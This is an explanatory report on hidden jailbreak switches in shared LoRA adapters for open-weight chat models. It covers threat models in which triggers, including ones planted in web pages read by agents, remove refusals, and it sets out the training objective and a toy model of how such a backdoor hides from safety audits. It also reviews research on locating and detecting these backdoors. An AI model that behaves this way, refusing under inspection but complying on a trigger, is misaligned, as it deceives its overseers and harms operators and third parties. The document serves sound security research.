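# Hidden jailbreak switches in shared adapters for safety-aligned chat models

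## What is a hidden jailbreak switch in an adapter?

An adapter is a small add-on file that changes how a language model behaves without replacing the model. People train adapters to make a general chat model better at a particular job, such as answering medical questions or writing code, and many publish them for others to download. A hidden jailbreak switch is a behaviour that someone has trained into an adapter. The model still refuses harmful requests in ordinary use, but it stops refusing when a chosen phrase or other chosen condition appears in the conversation.

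Suppose a developer adds a medical adapter from a public site to an open chat model. The adapter improves the model's scores on medical questions, as advertised. As a check, the developer also gives the model fifty plainly harmful requests, and it declines them all. But the model would have answered most of them if a particular phrase had been added to each. The check could not reveal this because none of the requests contained the phrase.

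That case is invented, but researchers have built most of its parts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, imagined a medical adapter that promotes a drug company's name when a certain symptom comes up. They then made coding and maths adapters with hidden behaviours for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. On a standard set of short programming problems, the model alone scored 0.174. A clean coding adapter raised that to 0.198, and two adapters with hidden behaviours scored 0.194 and 0.220. One of those two inserted a planted company name in 85% of answers on the chosen subject, while the clean adapter never inserted it. The differences in coding scores are too small to rank the adapters, so a user looking only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean one. The team planted slanted opinions and product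 names but did not target refusals. An overlapping team, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), later added jailbreaking to the planted behaviours in *LoRATK*.

### Chat models, safety training and refusal

A language model takes in text and continues it one short piece, called a token, at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, most of them arranged in large tables called matrices. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer as an assistant. Some developers keep the weights private and offer access only through their own service. Others publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model. Anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and share it, and the developer cannot recall it.

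Open-weight chat models normally come with safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Because the weights are public, anyone can edit that behaviour after release, as Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* A refusal here means a reply that declines the request and withholds what the user asked for. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports a pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Full refusals made up 57% of the replies. Another 15% warned the user about the danger but still supplied the content, which counts as compliance. Counting stock phrases of apology is therefore a rough way to measure refusal. Young compared such counts with an automatic judge's verdicts on models whose refusals he had tried to remove, and the two differed by about 7 percentage points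 per model.

A company that runs a chat model as a service can add other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs or logs that staff review. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine usually has none of these. The main protection is then the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is stored in the weights that an adapter changes.

### Low-rank adaptation

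Nearly all shared adapters for chat models use one technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. When the *LoRATK* team inspected the adapters published for four popular models in May 2025, more than 92% for each model were of this kind. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and learns a correction to some of the matrices. For a single weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is

W' = W + BA

where A and B are two much thinner matrices. Take a W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, a common size in models of seven or eight billion parameters, and choose a rank r of 16. Then:

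- A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. It projects the 4096 numbers that arrive at this point in the model down to 16.
- B has 4096 rows and 16 columns. It projects those 16 numbers back up to 4096, and the model adds the result to what W would have produced alone.

A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for this matrix, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in W. The product BA is the same size as W and can change every entry in it, but only in patterns that pass through the 16-number bottleneck. The term "low-rank" refers to this restriction.

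Notation varies, even within a single paper. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) writes the correction as sBA, where the scaling factor s sets its strength, but later writes the product as AB. Readers can tell the two matrices apart by their shapes, whatever the order of the letters. The matrix that reduces the input to r numbers acts first.

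A full adapter repeats this for many matrices. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that many of the studies use, has 224 matrices that LoRA can target. Adapter files are still small. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that a typical adapter for Llama-2-7B is about 10 megabytes, while the model itself is 14 gigabytes.

A small file still has plenty of room for a hidden rule. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random text and found that they store between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable number. At that rate, the 131,072 numbers in the example could hold roughly 33 to 56 kilobytes, and a short phrase takes up a few dozen bytes. Tan and colleagues did not measure how much capacity a jailbreak switch needs, so the comparison shows only that an adapter can't be assumed safe because its file is small.

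The user can also merge the correction into the model by computing W + BA once and saving the result. The saved model is an ordinary model of the original size, with no separate adapter file, and it includes whatever the adapter contained.

### Backdoors, triggers and the switch

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a chosen word, phrase or other condition. Write f for the clean model, g for the model with the backdoor, x for a prompt and t for the trigger. For ordinary prompts, g(x) is close to f(x), but when t accompanies x, g departs from f in the way the attacker chose. This happens without anyone intervening. At each matrix, the adapter adds BA multiplied by the input, so one fixed file can add little for one prompt and a great deal for another.

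Triggers need not look odd. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company ProjectDiscovery, which gives a rare phrase, a customer's name and a future date as examples. A trigger also need not be a fixed string. One experiment in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the style of the whole prompt, heavy youth slang, as the trigger.

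The planted behaviour varies just as widely. ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored model that answered requests normally inside a coding tool until the trigger appeared, then sent out the project's credentials. A jailbreak switch is a backdoor that removes refusals, an objective the LessWrong post calls "anti-refusal". The model looks safe to an inspector, but anyone who knows the trigger can get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

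Two measurements describe how well a switch works. The triggered compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when the trigger is present, which research papers usually call the attack success rate. The untriggered compliance rate is the same share without the trigger. The compliance gap is the first rate minus the second. Suppose a model answers 3 of 100 harmful requests without the trigger and 88 of the same 100 with it. The gap is then 85 percentage points. A well-hidden switch needs a high triggered rate and an untriggered rate close to that of the base model, which is the model the user attaches the adapter to.

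### Other ways a model comes to answer harmful requests

A model may answer harmful requests for reasons other than a hidden switch, and three of these reasons are easy to confuse with a switch. The table shows what a tester would typically see in each case, including after removing the adapter or going back to the original model.

| | Harmful requests alone | Same requests with the phrase | Original model, with the phrase |
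|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak switch | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Openly uncensored model | answers | answers | refuses |
| Jailbreak prompt | refuses | answers | answers |
| Accidental loss of refusals | answers some | answers some | refuses |

An openly uncensored model has had its refusals removed for every prompt, usually as an advertised feature. According to *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), the standard method is abliteration, which deletes from the weights the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity strongly associated with refusing. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for open models. With compressed copies, merged models and related datasets, the total was 12,360 repositories. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting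 a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models for July 2026, counting those with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". This total and the 12,360 measure different things, because 10a Labs searched by keyword and used a language model to sort the results.

Openly uncensored models may do harm, but they do not mislead a tester. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, two models without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests, with no special phrase, so a few direct questions would have exposed either one. An openly uncensored model can still hide some other backdoor, such as one that steals credentials, and ProjectDiscovery chose abliterated models for its headline because so many people download them without checking them. But a jailbreak switch would have little purpose in such a model, which has almost no refusals left to switch off. It is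 more useful in a model that still refuses, because people have some reason to trust that model.

A jailbreak prompt is wording that gets an unmodified model to answer what it would normally refuse, by exploiting a weakness that remains after safety training. The wording can be ordinary. In the same pilot, changing only the stated reason for a request, from an explicit wish to cause harm to a claim of research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. So a phrase that makes a model with an adapter more compliant does not prove that the adapter contains a switch. The tester also has to try the phrase on the base model alone. If compliance rises by as much there, the weakness was already in the base model.

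Refusals can also disappear by accident. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training for another purpose undid a model's safety training. An adapter maker with no bad intent can therefore publish a file that weakens refusals. This damage needs no trigger, so the untriggered compliance rate rises and the compliance gap may not change much. Ordinary harmful test prompts have a fair chance of catching this damage, but not of catching a well-made switch.

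### How people share and swap adapters

Liu, Je and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, with over 1,000 fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct alone. They tested 958 user-made adapters for that model on 62 tasks. On some tasks, several adapters beat the base model by more than 5% in relative terms, but hardly any helped on others. A user who wants a better model therefore has reason to try several strangers' adapters.

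Trying several adapters is easy because programs that run open-weight models, such as vLLM, let users swap them while the base model stays loaded. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes a commercial image-generation service with 874 adapters, where 22.3% of requests used at least one. Those adapters changed images and had no chat refusals to remove, so the figure indicates only how routine swapping has become.

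Quality control on the public sites is thin. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked a random sample of 80 public adapters to see whether each one's declared base model was exactly the one under test and whether its weight changes were large enough to have any effect. Only six (7.5%) passed. Among those that would load, 66% had a base-model mismatch. The team separately found a "code" adapter that changed the weights so little that the model behaved as if no adapter were attached.

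Most of this looks like carelessness, and none of it is evidence of backdoors, but it suggests that many people upload and download adapters without even confirming that the file fits the model. Stricter use of the two checks would not expose a switch. Aharon and colleagues note that an adapter can pass both and still contain a backdoor or a jailbreak, because the checks show which model the file is for and how much it changes that model, but not what the change does.

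## Who would use such a switch, and who would be harmed?

An adapter with a jailbreak switch could pass both of those checks, but it is less obvious why anyone would make one. Openly uncensored models are plentiful and popular. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 LessWrong post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that people have downloaded some of them millions of times. Hugging Face rarely intervenes. Stokel-Walker reports that it took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other uncensored models stayed up. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open model therefore doesn't need a secret phrase or a stranger's adapter.

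This objection holds as long as the person who wants the harmful answers also controls the model. It weakens when the roles of author, operator and user are split among different people. The author trains the adapter and knows the trigger, the operator attaches the adapter to a base model and runs the combined model, and the user types the prompts.

An operator who did not make the adapter has to decide whether to trust it, and an openly uncensored one is easy to detect. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) trained two Llama-2 chat models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop their refusals outright. Compliance on 300 harmful questions rose from under 5% to between 94% and 100%. Any audit would reveal that change, and a little further safety training brought the rate back to zero. Cao and colleagues argue that such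 a model is unlikely to be released or used, whereas one with a hidden trigger can pass the audit. The adapter's author therefore hides the switch to deceive whoever inspects the model.

Adapter authors and operators often don't know each other. Most adapters come from individual developers, and *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) notes that users tend to choose adapters that are effective and easy to access.

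The roles can combine in several ways, and four cases cover most of what a jailbreak switch might do.

| Case | Operator | Who supplies the trigger | Who is unaware of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One person in every role | the author | the author | nobody |
| (b) Outsider with the phrase | someone who downloaded the adapter | the author, or someone the author told | the operator |
| (c) Accident | someone who downloaded the adapter | a user who has never heard of it | the operator and the user |
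| (d) Trigger in a text | someone who downloaded the adapter | whoever wrote the document or web page | the operator and the user |

### (a) One person in every role

A person who trains the adapter, loads it at home and types all the prompts gains almost nothing from a hidden switch, because they could simply remove the refusals. Any harm comes from what they do with the answers, and an openly uncensored model would have allowed the same harm. These claims rest mostly on argument, though the number of uncensored models in circulation suggests that people who want one choose one that is openly uncensored.

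A switch is useful to this person only when somebody else is involved. The owner of a shared computer might want the model to refuse everyone else. A developer who makes an adapter and also runs a service with it might need to satisfy an outside auditor, and could use the switch to deceive them. Cao and colleagues point out that some licences may require developers who build on open models to carry out safety audits.

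### (b) An outsider who knows the trigger

Suppose a small company downloads a customer-service adapter and attaches it to an open chat model. Its staff try some harmful requests, see the model refuse them, and put the chatbot on the company's website. The adapter's author then visits the site, adds the trigger phrase to a harmful request, and gets an answer the company believes its chatbot would never give. The author could also sell the phrase or post it on a forum.

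*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes this kind of attacker, who plants a trigger during training, waits for someone else to deploy the model, and then adds the trigger to any prompt instead of searching for a jailbreak prompt that works. Rando and Tramèr did not use adapters. Their attacker was one of the people who rate a model's replies during safety training. Corrupting the automatic scorer that learns from the ratings was fairly easy, but carrying the behaviour over into the finished chat model was hard, partly because the attacker could not choose what the model was trained to say. An adapter's author can choose this, because the author controls the whole training process.

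In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study the adapter version, in which the operator trusts the base model but has no reason to trust the adapter. They trained maths adapters with five kinds of backdoor for three open chat models. Without any defence, the triggered compliance rate was between 69% and 83%. This laboratory evidence supports the technical step in case (b), that a phrase can unlock answers in a model with a useful adapter attached, but it does not show that anyone has done this to a live service.

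The original objection also comes back here in a weaker form. An outsider who wants instructions for something dangerous can still download an uncensored model, and for a general question that would usually do. There are some reasons to prefer another person's service, all of them a matter of argument:

- The service may run a larger model than the outsider's own hardware can handle, at the operator's expense.
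- It may be connected to tools or private data that no download includes.
- The outsider may want to embarrass the operator by publishing what the chatbot wrote.

Who is harmed depends on why someone uses the switch. In the last case it is mainly the operator, who has to explain replies that its own tests had seemed to rule out. If the outsider wants dangerous information, the potential victims are third parties, but the switch adds little to the danger that uncensored models already pose. Connected tools are a more serious concern, because a model that will not refuse can use them to take actions as well as write text. Even then, an operator who relies on the model's refusals to protect customer records is putting those records at risk even without a switch.

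The operator also has the best chance of noticing the switch in case (b). The switch removes the model's refusals but leaves any separate output filter in place. If the operator keeps logs, they will show harmful requests that the model answered, each containing the same phrase.

### (c) A user who meets the trigger by accident

*LoRATK* gives the most detailed account of how a bad adapter would reach people in its threat model, meaning its assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do. Liu and colleagues argue that people would download a stranger's adapter because it improves a task they care about, such as answering questions or playing a fictional character. This responds to a common complaint about backdoor research, that people have no reason to download a stranger's model when well-known developers offer tested ones.

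The team also assumes that people mostly run these adapters on their own machines, where nobody else can intervene. They contrast this with Character.AI, a role-playing service that added safeguards for conversations about self-harm after a 14-year-old user died. That case did not involve a backdoor.

Third, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't control whether users download the adapter or type the trigger. They consider this reasonable because earlier work shows that almost any sensible phrase can serve as a trigger, so an attacker can choose one that users are likely to type.

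An attacker can rely on unsuspecting users to set off some hidden triggers. For example, an adapter might smear an election candidate whenever the candidate's name comes up. People type candidates' names all the time, and each one who does gets the slanted answer. This approach works much less well for a jailbreak switch, because the trigger has no visible effect on its own. A user who happens to type the phrase while asking for a soup recipe gets a soup recipe. The switch matters only if the same conversation also contains a request that the model would otherwise have refused.

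Suppose, for illustration, that the phrase appears in one conversation in 1,000, and a request the model would refuse appears in one in 200. If the two are unrelated, then in a million conversations a smearing backdoor would act 1,000 times, while a jailbreak switch would change about five answers. The switch would change more answers if the phrase tended to appear alongside such requests, but then an ordinary safety test would also be more likely to include the phrase, and the author would risk discovery.

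Those few conversations could still matter. The worst is probably one in which a person in distress asks about self-harm, because there the refusal protects the person asking. A user who only wants harmful answers is effectively in case (a) and can get an uncensored model.

The evidence that attackers pick triggers for people to hit by accident comes from malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes three malicious models that responded to an everyday phrase by telling coding agents to download and run a script. That attacker wanted a common trigger because each use could infect another machine. Someone planting a jailbreak switch would want a rare one, because each accidental use gives the operator a chance to discover the switch.

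For a jailbreak switch, two of the assumptions in *LoRATK* also conflict. Nobody oversees the home user, who has little need of a switch. The outsider in case (b) could use one but has to go through an operator who may be keeping logs. This conflict doesn't undermine the team's jailbreak measurements, which record what a model does once the trigger is present, whoever put it there. But it makes a high triggered compliance rate weak evidence of how many people would be harmed.

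### (d) A trigger in a document or web page

Many chat models now work as agents that read web pages, files and the output of other programs, and act on a user's behalf. Any of that material can contain a trigger that neither the user nor the operator typed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists adapters among the components that can stay dormant until an agent meets a particular prompt, context or stage of tool use.

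In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents that handled simulated customer-service tasks or browsed websites. When the trigger appeared in something an agent read, the agent leaked confidential user information in over 80% of cases, yet it still did its ordinary work well. Four guardrail models, which screen an agent's behaviour for danger, failed to stop the leaks. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a planted trigger can also make a model follow instructions hidden in the content it reads, despite training meant to prevent this.

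Both teams planted backdoors that trigger a specific action or make the model obey inserted text. Neither tested a backdoor that removes refusals. A web page containing only the trigger for such a backdoor would switch off the model's refusals, but the user, who probably wanted a summary, would still get one as usual. To cause harm, the page would also have to contain a request that the model normally refuses, and the model would have to treat that text as an instruction.

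Refusal training may not stop an agent from leaking files. Sending a file to an outside address is harmful only when the file's owner didn't ask for it, and a model that has learned to refuse bomb-making questions may not have learned to recognize that. An attacker who wants data would do better to train the model to leak it directly, as Boisvert and colleagues did. A jailbreak switch makes more sense if the page tells an agent to do something plainly malicious, such as attacking another company's computers, which a safety-trained model might well refuse. The victims would then include both that company and the operator, whose machine would appear to be the source of the attack. This version of case (d) is plausible, but the only evidence for it is by analogy.

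### Has anyone found one outside research?

Two news searches and one web search in early December 2026 found no documented case of an adapter with a hidden jailbreak switch outside research. This search was small, but some of the sources that come closest to reporting a case are about other things. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* warns about hidden triggers in downloaded models and adapters and states that this "has already happened in the wild". Its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration rather than a criminal attack. People uploaded a model that gave false information, which had nothing to do with refusals.

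The largest recent scan could not show whether such switches are in use, because it looked for malware and tampered prompt templates, not for behaviour stored in the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that behaviour stored in the weights is much harder to find, because a model with a learned trigger runs no malicious code and behaves normally under almost all conditions. A jailbreak switch would be especially hard to notice. When stolen credentials are used, somebody eventually notices, but an unlocked answer may be seen only by the person who asked for it.

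Switches could exist without anyone having reported them, but it is also quite possible that almost nobody has bothered to make one. Attackers have more profitable things to hide in a model, such as code that gives them control of a machine, and anyone who only wants a model without refusals can download one openly. It seems more likely at present that switches are rare than that they have gone unreported, but this depends on uncensored models staying easy to get. If hosting sites began to remove those models in large numbers, or accepted only adapters that pass a safety test, authors would have a much better reason to hide what their adapters do.

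## How can one small file make a model refuse and comply?

An adapter with a jailbreak switch has to let the model refuse a harmful request but make it comply when the same request contains the trigger. One fixed file can do both because the correction it adds depends on the input. Training has to keep that correction small for harmful requests without the trigger and make it large for those with it.

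To act as a switch, the adapter only has to detect the trigger and stop the refusal. It doesn't have to teach the model anything dangerous, because a base model that refuses to explain something often has the relevant knowledge already. This is why abliteration works by deletion alone.

### The training objective

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BACKDOORLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, give the objective in a general form. Training looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible, on average over the examples:

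L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x′), y′)

- x is an ordinary prompt, and y is the response a well-behaved model should give.
- x′ is a prompt with the trigger, and y′ is the response the attacker wants.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output f moves away from the target.
- λ sets how much the triggered examples count. A larger λ makes the backdoor more reliable at some risk to ordinary behaviour.

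Training an adapter changes only the numbers in A and B. The first term can include examples of the adapter's advertised task, such as answering medical questions, so the same training can teach both the useful skill and the hidden behavior.

The first term keeps refusals in place only if the ordinary examples include harmful requests that the model should refuse. Compare two models that training might arrive at, one that answers everything and one with a switch:

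| Training example | Target | Model that answers everything | Model with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | answer | correct | correct |
| Harmful request with the trigger | answer | correct | correct |
| Harmful request alone | refuse | wrong | correct |

Without the third kind of example, the two models have the same loss. Some refusals might survive because the base model starts out with them, but the objective would do nothing to preserve them. With the third kind of example, similar requests have opposite targets and only the trigger reliably distinguishes them, so training can lower the loss only by making the model depend on the trigger.

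Li and colleagues included such examples in their jailbreak experiments, pairing untriggered harmful requests with safe responses. This trains the model to keep refusing when the trigger is absent, but doesn't guarantee that it will. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance without the trigger still rose from 21% to between 27% and 38%.

### A toy model of the switch

The arithmetic of a switch fits in a model with a single weight matrix and an adapter of rank one. All the numbers in this example are invented. At rank one, A is a single row of numbers, a, and B is a single column, b. For an input x, the adapter adds

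b(a·x)

The product a·x is one number, which is large when x resembles the pattern in a. Suppose training has made a into a detector for the trigger and has pointed b away from refusing. Let "refusal strength" measure how strongly the matrix's output favours a refusal, and let the model refuse whenever that strength is above 1. Each unit of a·x lowers it by 0.8:

refusal strength = strength in the base model − 0.8 × (a·x)

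| Prompt | Strength in base model | a·x | Strength with adapter | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no trigger | 3 | 0.02 | 2.98 | refuses |
| Harmful, with trigger | 3 | 5 | −1 | answers |
| Harmless, no trigger | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | answers |
| Harmless, with trigger | 0.2 | 5 | −3.8 | answers |

For the harmful request, the reply changes from refusal to compliance once a·x passes 2.5. Below that point, the adapter weakens the model's tendency to refuse without changing the reply, so a tester who looks only at replies would notice nothing. With the trigger, the adapter pushes just as strongly against refusal on the harmless request, but the model already complies with that request.

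The attack can also fail in the toy model. If a detected harmful requests in general instead of the trigger, a·x would be large in both of the first two rows, and the model would be openly uncensored. This can happen when the training data contains no examples of harmful requests being refused.

A rank-16 adapter has 16 such pairs for each weight matrix it modifies, and their effects add up. Some pairs could improve the model's medical answers while others operate the switch. Some evidence supports reading A as a set of detectors and B as a set of pushes. Zhu and colleagues froze one matrix at a time and found that A extracts features from the input while B maps them to the desired output (cited in Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*).

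### Where real networks differ

A real adapter's matrix receives the representation of one token at a time. The trigger may come at the start of a long prompt, but whether the model refuses or answers is determined only as its reply begins. A detector can register the trigger at that point only if the attention layers have carried information about it forward. The base model's attention layers do this for all text, so an adapter can use this mechanism without having to create it.

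The detector can also respond to phrases that resemble the attacker's trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model, with a backdoor that made hijacking attempts pass as harmless if they cited a particular technical standard. In a small Qwen model, other citations from the same series set off the backdoor 96% of the time, while citations in the same format from other organizations did so only 17% of the time.

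A small Llama model given the same training data learned to respond to the first token of the phrase instead. In the two Llama adapters whose backdoor worked reliably, an unrelated nonsense phrase starting with that token triggered it in 85% and 90% of cases. The original trigger in capital letters, which the model splits into different tokens, mostly failed. So an attacker who chooses the phrase does not fully control which feature of it the model learns to rely on.

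The update is also more spread out than in the toy model. If a backdoor consisted of one detector and one push, the product BA might show a single unusually strong direction in the affected matrices. Lelle looked for this in 34 adapters, 30 of them with the backdoor. Most direct measures of this concentration did little better than chance at distinguishing the backdoored adapters from the others, while the overall size of the updates, compared across many matrices, did much better. However, one measure of how evenly the feed-forward updates spread over their directions did separate the groups fairly well, so Lelle goes a little too far in treating the results as a decisive rejection of the single-direction picture.

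### The refusal direction

Treating refusal as one number sounds like the crudest part of the toy model, but it has some experimental basis. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo and colleagues compute a refusal direction using a method from Arditi and colleagues (2024). They give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and record its activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer. They then average each set and subtract:

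refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

How far a prompt's activation lies along this direction roughly corresponds to refusal strength in the toy model. Abliteration deletes the direction and removes refusals for every prompt, which suggests that the direction helps cause refusals rather than just accompanying them. On this view, a jailbreak switch has a similar effect, but only when the trigger is present.

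The subtraction may capture the model's recognition of a dangerous subject as well as its tendency to refuse, because it includes whatever separates the two sets of requests on average. The resulting direction also depends on the prompts chosen and differs from layer to layer, so "the" refusal direction is shorthand for a family of directions.

Measurements on backdoored adapters are also hard to reconcile with the toy model. Huo and colleagues show that the change an adapter makes to the refusal direction equals its average effect on harmful requests minus its average effect on harmless ones. In the toy model, both effects are close to zero without the trigger, so the direction should hardly move. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five adapters with jailbreak backdoors turned the direction substantially even on prompts without the trigger, while a clean maths adapter turned it only moderately.

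The real backdoors therefore changed the model's internal response to harmful requests even when they were supposed to be inactive. Some of the difference may come from the training data, because the clean adapter was trained only on maths, and training on harmful requests of any kind might move the direction. A fairer comparison would add an adapter trained to refuse harmful requests, with no trigger. The direction also doesn't seem to account for everything a switch does. When the team steered the models back towards the original direction as a defence, average triggered compliance fell but stayed between 39% and 50%.

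Refusals may be easier to shift than some other behaviours. Li and colleagues tried the same date-like trigger with several planted behaviours on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The trigger produced the intended negative tone in only 13% of cases, but it made the model comply with 93% of harmful requests, compared with 10% without it. The team suggests that triggers made of numbers are too indistinct for a model to associate with a behaviour, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model learned to drop its refusals in response to the same trigger. The model may already have been able to answer harmful requests once it stopped refusing, whereas training had to teach it a hostile tone.

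### Which part of the adapter holds the backdoor?

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models, has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens and uses four matrices, Q, K, V and O, that an adapter can change. The feed-forward part then processes each token's representation separately, using three more matrices in Llama and Qwen models. A simple way to locate a backdoor is to delete only the adapter's changes to one part and see whether the trigger still works.

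*LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two backdoored versions of the team's maths adapter for Llama-2-7B. One inserted a company name into answers on a chosen subject. The other made answers about a politician negative, and the team scored their positivity from 0 to 100.

| Part of the adapter removed | Answers with the planted name | Positivity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
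| Q | 95.0% | 32.6 |
| K | 90.0% | 29.7 |
| V | 75.0% | 63.3 |
| O | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35.0% | 68.7 |

The feed-forward part clearly mattered most for the planted name, but the evidence is weaker for the negative answers. Relative to a clean adapter's positivity score of 76.2, removing the feed-forward part recovered 83% of the lost positivity, while removing V alone recovered 71%. That backdoor seems to have depended on both parts working together. The comparison is also uneven, because the feed-forward part usually covers three matrices in each layer and V is only one.

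Removing the feed-forward part, which the backdoors relied on most, did not damage the adapters' advertised maths skill in this case. After the removal, the two backdoored adapters scored 0.308 and 0.305 on a maths test, compared with 0.302 for the clean adapter and 0.277 for Llama-2-7B alone.

The later *LoRATK* experiments gave a much clearer result. Liu and colleagues took an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that produced negative replies, divided it into the same five parts, and tried all 30 ways of removing between one and four of them. The backdoor worked 100% of the time in the 15 versions that kept the feed-forward part, including the one with no other parts, and never worked in the 15 versions without it.

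Deleting part of an adapter is a blunt test, because it may disturb the model in ways unrelated to the backdoor. Lelle used a finer method called causal patching on the prompt-sorting adapter for the small Qwen model. It works in three steps:

1. Run a clean adapter on prompts that contain the trigger, and save the outputs of one type of matrix over four neighbouring layers.
2. Run the backdoored adapter on the same prompts, but replace its outputs at those places with the saved ones.
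3. Count how often the trigger still works. A large drop means that the backdoor depends on what happens at those places.

Before patching, the trigger worked on 22 of 30 prompts. Lelle tried the procedure at 25 positions across the model's 28 layers, for two feed-forward matrices and one attention matrix.

| Matrix patched | Fewest prompts on which the trigger still worked | Positions where it worked on under 30% of prompts |
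|---|---|---|
| "Down" (feed-forward) | 1 of 30 | 13 of 25 |
| "Gate" (feed-forward) | 3 of 30 | 6 of 25 |
| V (attention) | 14 of 30 | 0 of 25 |

The strongest effects came from the middle to late layers. The "down" matrix writes the feed-forward result back into the model's running representation, so it is a natural place for a push like the one in the toy model. The "gate" matrix changed more during backdoor training, but replacing its output had less effect, so a backdoor does not necessarily act where the weights changed most.

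Lelle concludes that V plays no causal part, but a fall from 22 prompts to 14 is hard to dismiss. The experiment also did not patch Q, K or O, and it compared only one clean adapter with one backdoored adapter. The evidence suggests that the feed-forward layers play the main role in the backdoored adapter, but attention may play a smaller one.

None of these experiments on location tested the removal of refusals. The two Liu teams removed parts from adapters that planted a name or a negative tone, and Lelle's adapter changed a one-word classification, so the results may not carry over to refusals. Li and colleagues point out that some backdoors always produce much the same reply, whereas a jailbreak backdoor has to work across many different requests and answers. In their tests, defences that almost eliminated a planted fixed reply left many jailbreak backdoors working.

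The closest evidence on refusals comes from another experiment in *LoRATK*. Liu and colleagues trained backdoors in the feed-forward layers alone and merged them with ordinary adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On one set of tasks, the backdoors worked about 96% of the time, averaged over three behaviours that included jailbreaking. If jailbreaking had always failed, that average could not have exceeded 67%. Changes to the feed-forward layers can therefore be enough to remove refusals in this model, though a jailbreak backdoor might still spread into the attention layers when training can change them too.

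Even that may not hold for every model. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, similar merged backdoors worked less than 2% of the time when the ordinary adapter changed only attention matrices. Other merged adapters with the same parts worked about 98% of the time, so the cause may be how the team combined the files rather than where the backdoor was.

### Does low rank make a backdoor harder to plant?

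Low rank might seem to offer some protection, because everything an adapter detects has to pass through a narrow bottleneck. Liang and colleagues develop this idea mathematically. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes a model's output for another. If only one layer differs between ordinary full training and LoRA, the two kernels are related by

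K(LoRA) = K(full) + hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′

Here h and h′ are the layer's inputs for the two examples, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Full training can use differences between the examples in any direction, while LoRA can use only those that A does not map to zero. For an input of 4096 numbers and a rank of 16, AᵀA keeps 16 directions and discards the other 4080. With the usual random starting values, it also scales the remaining 16 to about a third of their weight in full training.

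If the difference between a triggered and an untriggered prompt lies mostly in the discarded directions, it will be hard to learn during training. Liang and colleagues therefore predict that LoRA resists backdoors better than full training does. They also predict that LoRA copes worse with random errors in the training data. The argument assumes an extremely wide network whose kernel stays fixed during training. In practice A changes during training, which the team gives as a possible reason why the starting values affected resistance to random errors less than the theory had suggested.

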